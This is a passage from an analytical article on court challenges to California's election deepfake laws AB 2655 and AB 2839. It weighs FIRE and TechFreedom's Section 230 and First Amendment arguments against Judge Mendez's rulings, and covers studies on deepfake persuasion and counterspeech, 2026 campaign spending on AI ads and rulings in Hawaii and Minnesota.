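Their other reply is that Congress did intend a special exemption, because it wanted one national rule for the internet rather than different rules in each state. They cite trial court rulings in Washington and Tennessee that blocked state laws against hosting sex ads involving minors, but the Ninth Circuit doesn't have to follow those rulings. Section 230(e)(5) is better evidence. Congress added it more than 20 years after passing Section 230, to allow some state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Congress would have had little need to add it if states could already punish platforms for knowingly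 hosting illegal material.

Section 230 originally excluded federal criminal law, intellectual property law and some privacy law. FIRE and TechFreedom overstate the case when they write that it excluded only federal criminal law. The intellectual property exception is why the copyright takedown system can exist alongside Section 230. The additional exceptions don't help California much, since election law isn't on Congress's list.

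### Does AB 2655 cover too much speech?

An appeals court can uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge didn't use, so the plaintiffs and FIRE also ask the Ninth Circuit to find that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. FIRE and TechFreedom dispute the evidence of harm and argue for counterspeech. They also say the law fails strict scrutiny because it is not narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts much more speech than is needed to protect fair elections.

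FIRE and TechFreedom's best example is a deepfake that quotes a candidate accurately. In March 2026, Senate Republicans released an attack ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, speaks words that the real Talarico had written. The groups argue that AB 2655 would require platforms to remove a clip like this merely because the candidate never said the words aloud.

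A court might avoid that result by reading "say" to include writing. California could also reply that a fake performance adds to the text, since a sentence that looks harmless in an old post can sound cruel when an AI double says it with a smirk. But a label would deal with that problem, and AB 2655 requires removal during the 120-day period even if a label would be enough.

The example of a private dispute is weaker. FIRE and TechFreedom imagine a neighbour who posts about a quarrel with a candidate over a property line. AB 2655 would not cover an angry post, since it applies only to digitally made or altered audio and images that look authentic. To be covered, the neighbour would have to post a realistic fake, such as one showing the candidate tearing down a fence. That could well change votes, even though the subject isn't politics.

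FIRE and TechFreedom also object that the law covers posts that can do little harm, such as a private message or a clip in a small online group. The test in AB 2655 is whether a fake is "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and the law doesn't say how serious the harm must be. A court could decide that a clip seen by six people isn't likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, but harm to a reputation is easier to show. FIRE and TechFreedom expect platforms to remove such clips anyway in case they spread later. This version of the over-removal argument is plausible when a platform has already received a report.

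The 120-day period is harder to defend. A false story that appears the night before an election may leave a candidate no time to answer, but one that appears in July leaves months to respond. California sends voters their ballots about a month before election day, so a rule that covered only the last few days would begin after many people had voted. That might justify a period of about a month, which the Legislature chose when it amended AB 2839 in 2026, but it doesn't justify four months. FIRE and TechFreedom could have added that AB 2655's labelling rule begins even earlier, six months before the election.

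On this point they rely partly on *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a 2016 decision against an Ohio law on false campaign statements. They write that "the Supreme Court invalidated" the law, but the Sixth Circuit did. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in the case held only that the challengers could bring their lawsuit. The mistake makes the precedent sound stronger than it is, because the Ninth Circuit must follow the Supreme Court but can disagree with the Sixth Circuit.

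FIRE and TechFreedom also never mention that AB 2655 exempts satire and parody. The Talarico ad is neither, so the exemption wouldn't protect it, but any fair estimate of how much lawful speech the law would remove has to account for the exemption.

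## How did FIRE read the rulings, and where do they stop short of its position?

FIRE has treated the California rulings as support for its own view, and the outcome does support it, since Judge Mendez ruled against both laws. But Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. FIRE doubts that such an interest exists and says there is no evidence of harm. Under Mendez's reasoning, a state can try again with a narrower law, but FIRE's position would require the state to first prove that deepfakes do real damage.

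### What FIRE said after each ruling

FIRE updated its explainer nine days after the October 2024 injunction, noting that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had blocked AB 2839 on First Amendment grounds. It didn't mention that the court had called the state's interest compelling in the same order.

FIRE doesn't appear to have issued a statement on either ruling in August or September 2025. In an overview of state AI bills, FIRE (2026) wrote that the court in *Kohls v. Bonta* had "struck down California's election-related deepfake statute". That makes the result sound broader than it was, because the injunction protects only three plaintiffs. FIRE's summary also leaves out the compelling interest.

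In their March 2026 brief, FIRE and TechFreedom wrote that the court "properly held" that federal law preempts AB 2655. They then argued that the law also violates the First Amendment, a question Mendez had not decided. They didn't cite his ruling on AB 2839, although that law defines deceptive content in almost the same way. The omission is unsurprising, because appeals judges don't have to follow a trial judge's other opinions and citing the ruling would have drawn attention to a finding that the brief disputes.

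### Texas and New York

In December 2024 FIRE published an article opposing Texas bills that would ban the use of AI in election campaigns. The summary in FIRE's *News Archive* relies on a decision by a Texas appeals court, which had recently found a law limiting AI in election ads unconstitutional. That precedent was more relevant to Texas legislators than a preliminary order from California.

FIRE has also opposed bills in both states that would require a disclosure whenever someone uses AI to create or modify content. Courts allow the government to require some factual disclosures in commerce, such as the country of origin on meat, but FIRE argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that no such exception covers all AI-made speech. Mendez's ruling supports that argument because he applied strict scrutiny to a label that was factually true. However, one of his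 objections to California's label was that, if it stood alone, it would single out satire instead of covering deceptive content generally. A broader labelling law would avoid that objection but not his others.

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that AI providers tag their output with identification data and that large platforms preserve the tags, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). She also wanted to ban AI-generated ads that target political rivals. Gothamist reported in *As Hochul posts AI images of herself, she aims to ban the tech in political attack ads* (2026) that she had posted an AI image of herself as Rambo. FIRE objected in a February *New York Post* article by John Coleman, with a headline predicting that her plan "won't pass the First Amendment test". A ban on attack ads alone would leave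 flattering fakes legal, so it would be open to the viewpoint objection that Mendez made to AB 2839.

### Is the state's interest compelling?

FIRE and TechFreedom question whether a state has even a legitimate interest in protecting the public from false speech during campaigns. They quote a Washington Supreme Court decision that called this interest "patronizing and paternalistic". Mendez instead drew on U.S. Supreme Court opinions to describe the interest as preserving the integrity of elections and protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence".

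California's interest includes both letting officials correct what voters believe about a candidate's record, which sounds paternalistic, and stopping a caller who imitates the president and tells people not to vote, which is much easier to defend. The answer therefore depends on how that interest is described.

FIRE and Mendez also differ on proof. FIRE and TechFreedom rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about violent video games that required an "actual problem" and a direct causal link between the restricted speech and the harm. They also cite *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, in which the Eighth Circuit refused to accept common sense as proof that false political ads change election results. The Ninth Circuit must follow *Brown* but not *Arneson*. Mendez didn't apply *Brown*'s causation test. He found a real risk based on the New Hampshire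 robocall and evidence from the state's expert, Caltech professor R. Michael Alvarez (no connection to the Supreme Court case of that name).

Mendez went further than the California Attorney General, who wrote that fakes such as the robocall "could have deceived voters". Mendez wrote that they "have deceived voters and impaired free and fair elections", but he didn't identify anyone who stayed home because of the call. FIRE and TechFreedom, by contrast, understate the evidence. They write that California offers "only conjecture" and never mention Alvarez's declaration, which the state had filed in the same case.

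### What the experiments found

According to the California Attorney General's summary, Alvarez believed that deepfakes can confuse voters, reduce trust in elections and lead some people not to vote. He also called them "sticky", meaning they keep influencing viewers who have learned they are fake. The plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, a misinformation researcher at UC San Diego, replied in the *Declaration of John W. Ayers* (2025) that Alvarez had cited only three studies that tested political deepfakes, none of which measured voting.

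Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed Dutch participants a fake video in which a Christian Democrat politician joked about the crucifixion. On a seven-point scale, people who saw it rated him 4.31 on average, against 4.62 for those who didn't. Their opinion of his party did not change. Ayers called the effect minimal because the average rating stayed above the midpoint. That is a poor test, since a small loss of support can decide a close election. But the video was extreme, and the researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards, so a typical deepfake might have a smaller effect.

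Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed one group a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump that revealed the trick, and showed two other groups clips without the reveal. The clips did not make people significantly more likely to say that Obama had really used the insult, but more people answered "I don't know". The researchers took this as a sign of uncertainty. Ayers objected that "I don't know" is the correct answer, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private. His point about the question's wording is fair, and it makes the result hard for either side to use.

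In the newest of the three studies, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed participants invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren in several formats. By Ayers's calculation, the video deceived 42% of participants, audio 44% and text 42%. Average ratings of Warren were also nearly identical, between 41.9 and 42.7 out of 100. Ayers concluded that deepfakes pose no special danger. The study weakens the case for a law that covers fake videos but not written lies. It doesn't show that deepfakes are harmless, because about two in five viewers did not think the video was fake.

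FIRE is therefore right that these experiments don't show deepfakes changing votes, but they don't rule it out either, because nobody measured it. The claim about stickiness has even less evidence. Ayers searched for studies comparing how long the effects of deepfakes and other misinformation last and found none.

FIRE and TechFreedom cite *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a December 2024 study by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of cases from that year's elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. This supports FIRE's view that AI is a tool like any other. But the study covered what people made and why, not how voters reacted.

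### Does counterspeech reach the fakes?

Ayers also checked for counterspeech on posts from a public database of political deepfakes that Alvarez had cited. The database held 1,188 entries on 24 April 2025, which Ayers reduced to 656 distinct posts. He looked for a disclosure in the post itself, a fact-check such as X's Community Notes, a comment from another user, or a correct explanation from X's chatbot Grok. Community Notes are corrections that users write and that X displays when contributors with different views rate them helpful.

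| What Ayers found | Posts |
|---|---|
| At least one form of counterspeech | 406 |
| None, and the laws didn't cover the person shown | 62 |
| None, and outside the laws for another reason | 149 |
| None, and possibly covered | 39 |
| Total | 656 |

Ayers emphasised that 94.1% of the posts either had counterspeech or fell outside the laws; 61.9% had counterspeech. He checked whether the laws applied only for posts without counterspeech, so his figures don't show how often the posts covered by the laws had counterspeech.

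Even 61.9% is probably too high as a measure of what viewers saw. Ayers counted a post if Grok could explain it in 2025, but some of the posts date from before the 2024 election, and X had only recently added the Grok button, which viewers had to tap to see the explanation. He also counted a post if it had a single sceptical comment, and he didn't record whether any correction appeared before most people watched the clip. The database leans towards fakes that somebody has already spotted, since undetected ones are unlikely to be included.

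Research on Community Notes is more persuasive. Renault and colleagues (2024) studied about 285,000 notes and found that adding a note to a post cut reposts by 49.1% and made the post's author 80% more likely to delete it. The study covered misleading posts in general rather than deepfakes in particular.

The California Attorney General argued that fakes spread faster than corrections and that officials can't respond to clips they don't see, such as those in private groups or encrypted chats. Unseen clips limit counterspeech, but they also limit the two laws, because nobody can sue over a clip or report it without knowing about it. FIRE and TechFreedom reply that the internet must spread corrections as far and fast as falsehoods, but they offer no measurements. They also cite a February 2026 article by Bingbing Zhang about a study in which "inoculation" helped people spot political deepfakes.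 The study supports teaching voters what to look for more than it supports the claim that people already refute fakes quickly.

Mendez relied on Alvarez in finding a risk and on Ayers in finding that Community Notes and Grok were workable alternatives. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to show that less restrictive methods would fail, so the gaps in Ayers's count hurt the plaintiffs less than they otherwise would have. Alvarez had also weakened the state's case by writing that labels on misinformation are "generally effective" at limiting its credibility and spread.

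### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections involved far more AI content than the 2024 elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put spending on these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported on 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

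Neither figure shows that the ads deceived voters. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, and an undisclosed AI-generated shot of a cornfield doesn't mislead voters about a candidate. But the growth in spending makes FIRE's evidence look dated. The sources that its March 2026 brief cites on the effects of deepfakes all come from 2023 and 2024, when campaigns spent very little on such ads. Evidence that deepfakes mattered little in 2024 doesn't establish whether they mattered in 2026.

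### The narrower laws Mendez suggested

In his August 2025 ruling for the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez named several laws that might fit within existing exceptions to the First Amendment:

- a law against false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation
- a law against demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting
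- a version of AB 2839 that only candidates could use, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them

He didn't rule that any of these would be valid. He also suggested that the state could fund AI education or set up committees on deceptive election content. FIRE and TechFreedom likewise recommend education.

In its explainer, FIRE prefers to rely on existing law, mainly fraud and defamation. In September 2024 FIRE had objected that AB 2655 would block content "even if it isn't actually defamatory". The third law on Mendez's list comes close to this position because it would largely repeat defamation law. The Attorney General answered that defamation law protects reputations and does little about fakes that undermine trust in an election.

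The law on voting procedures would fill a gap in FIRE's approach. If an AI-generated county registrar announced the wrong election day, the lie might not hurt anyone's reputation. A lost vote also doesn't easily fit FIRE's description of fraud, which generally involves deceiving someone into giving up money or something else of material value. The Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. FIRE took no position on such a law in its explainer or its brief.

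The New Hampshire robocall shows that existing law can punish this kind of lie, though not reliably. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

California's 2026 amendments to AB 2839 followed Mendez's advice on who can sue, but not on voting procedures. The Legislature kept the public-confidence test that he had found too vague and extended it to the election "process", instead of specifically prohibiting lies about when and where to vote.

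### Courts in other states

On 30 January 2026, in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, Judge Shanlyn Park held that Hawaii's election deepfake law was unconstitutional too (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The law applied to anyone who recklessly distributed deceptive media despite the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". This wording reached even further than California's, because almost every campaign ad is meant to change how people vote.

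Kohls did worse in Minnesota than in California. In January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's deepfake law while his case continued. The Campaign Legal Center later cited the decision in defence of AB 2839. The judge found that Kohls had no standing to seek the order, because he labelled his videos as parody and the law covered only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. She didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. AB 2839 had a similar reasonable-person test, but Mendez concluded that it did cover Kohls's work.
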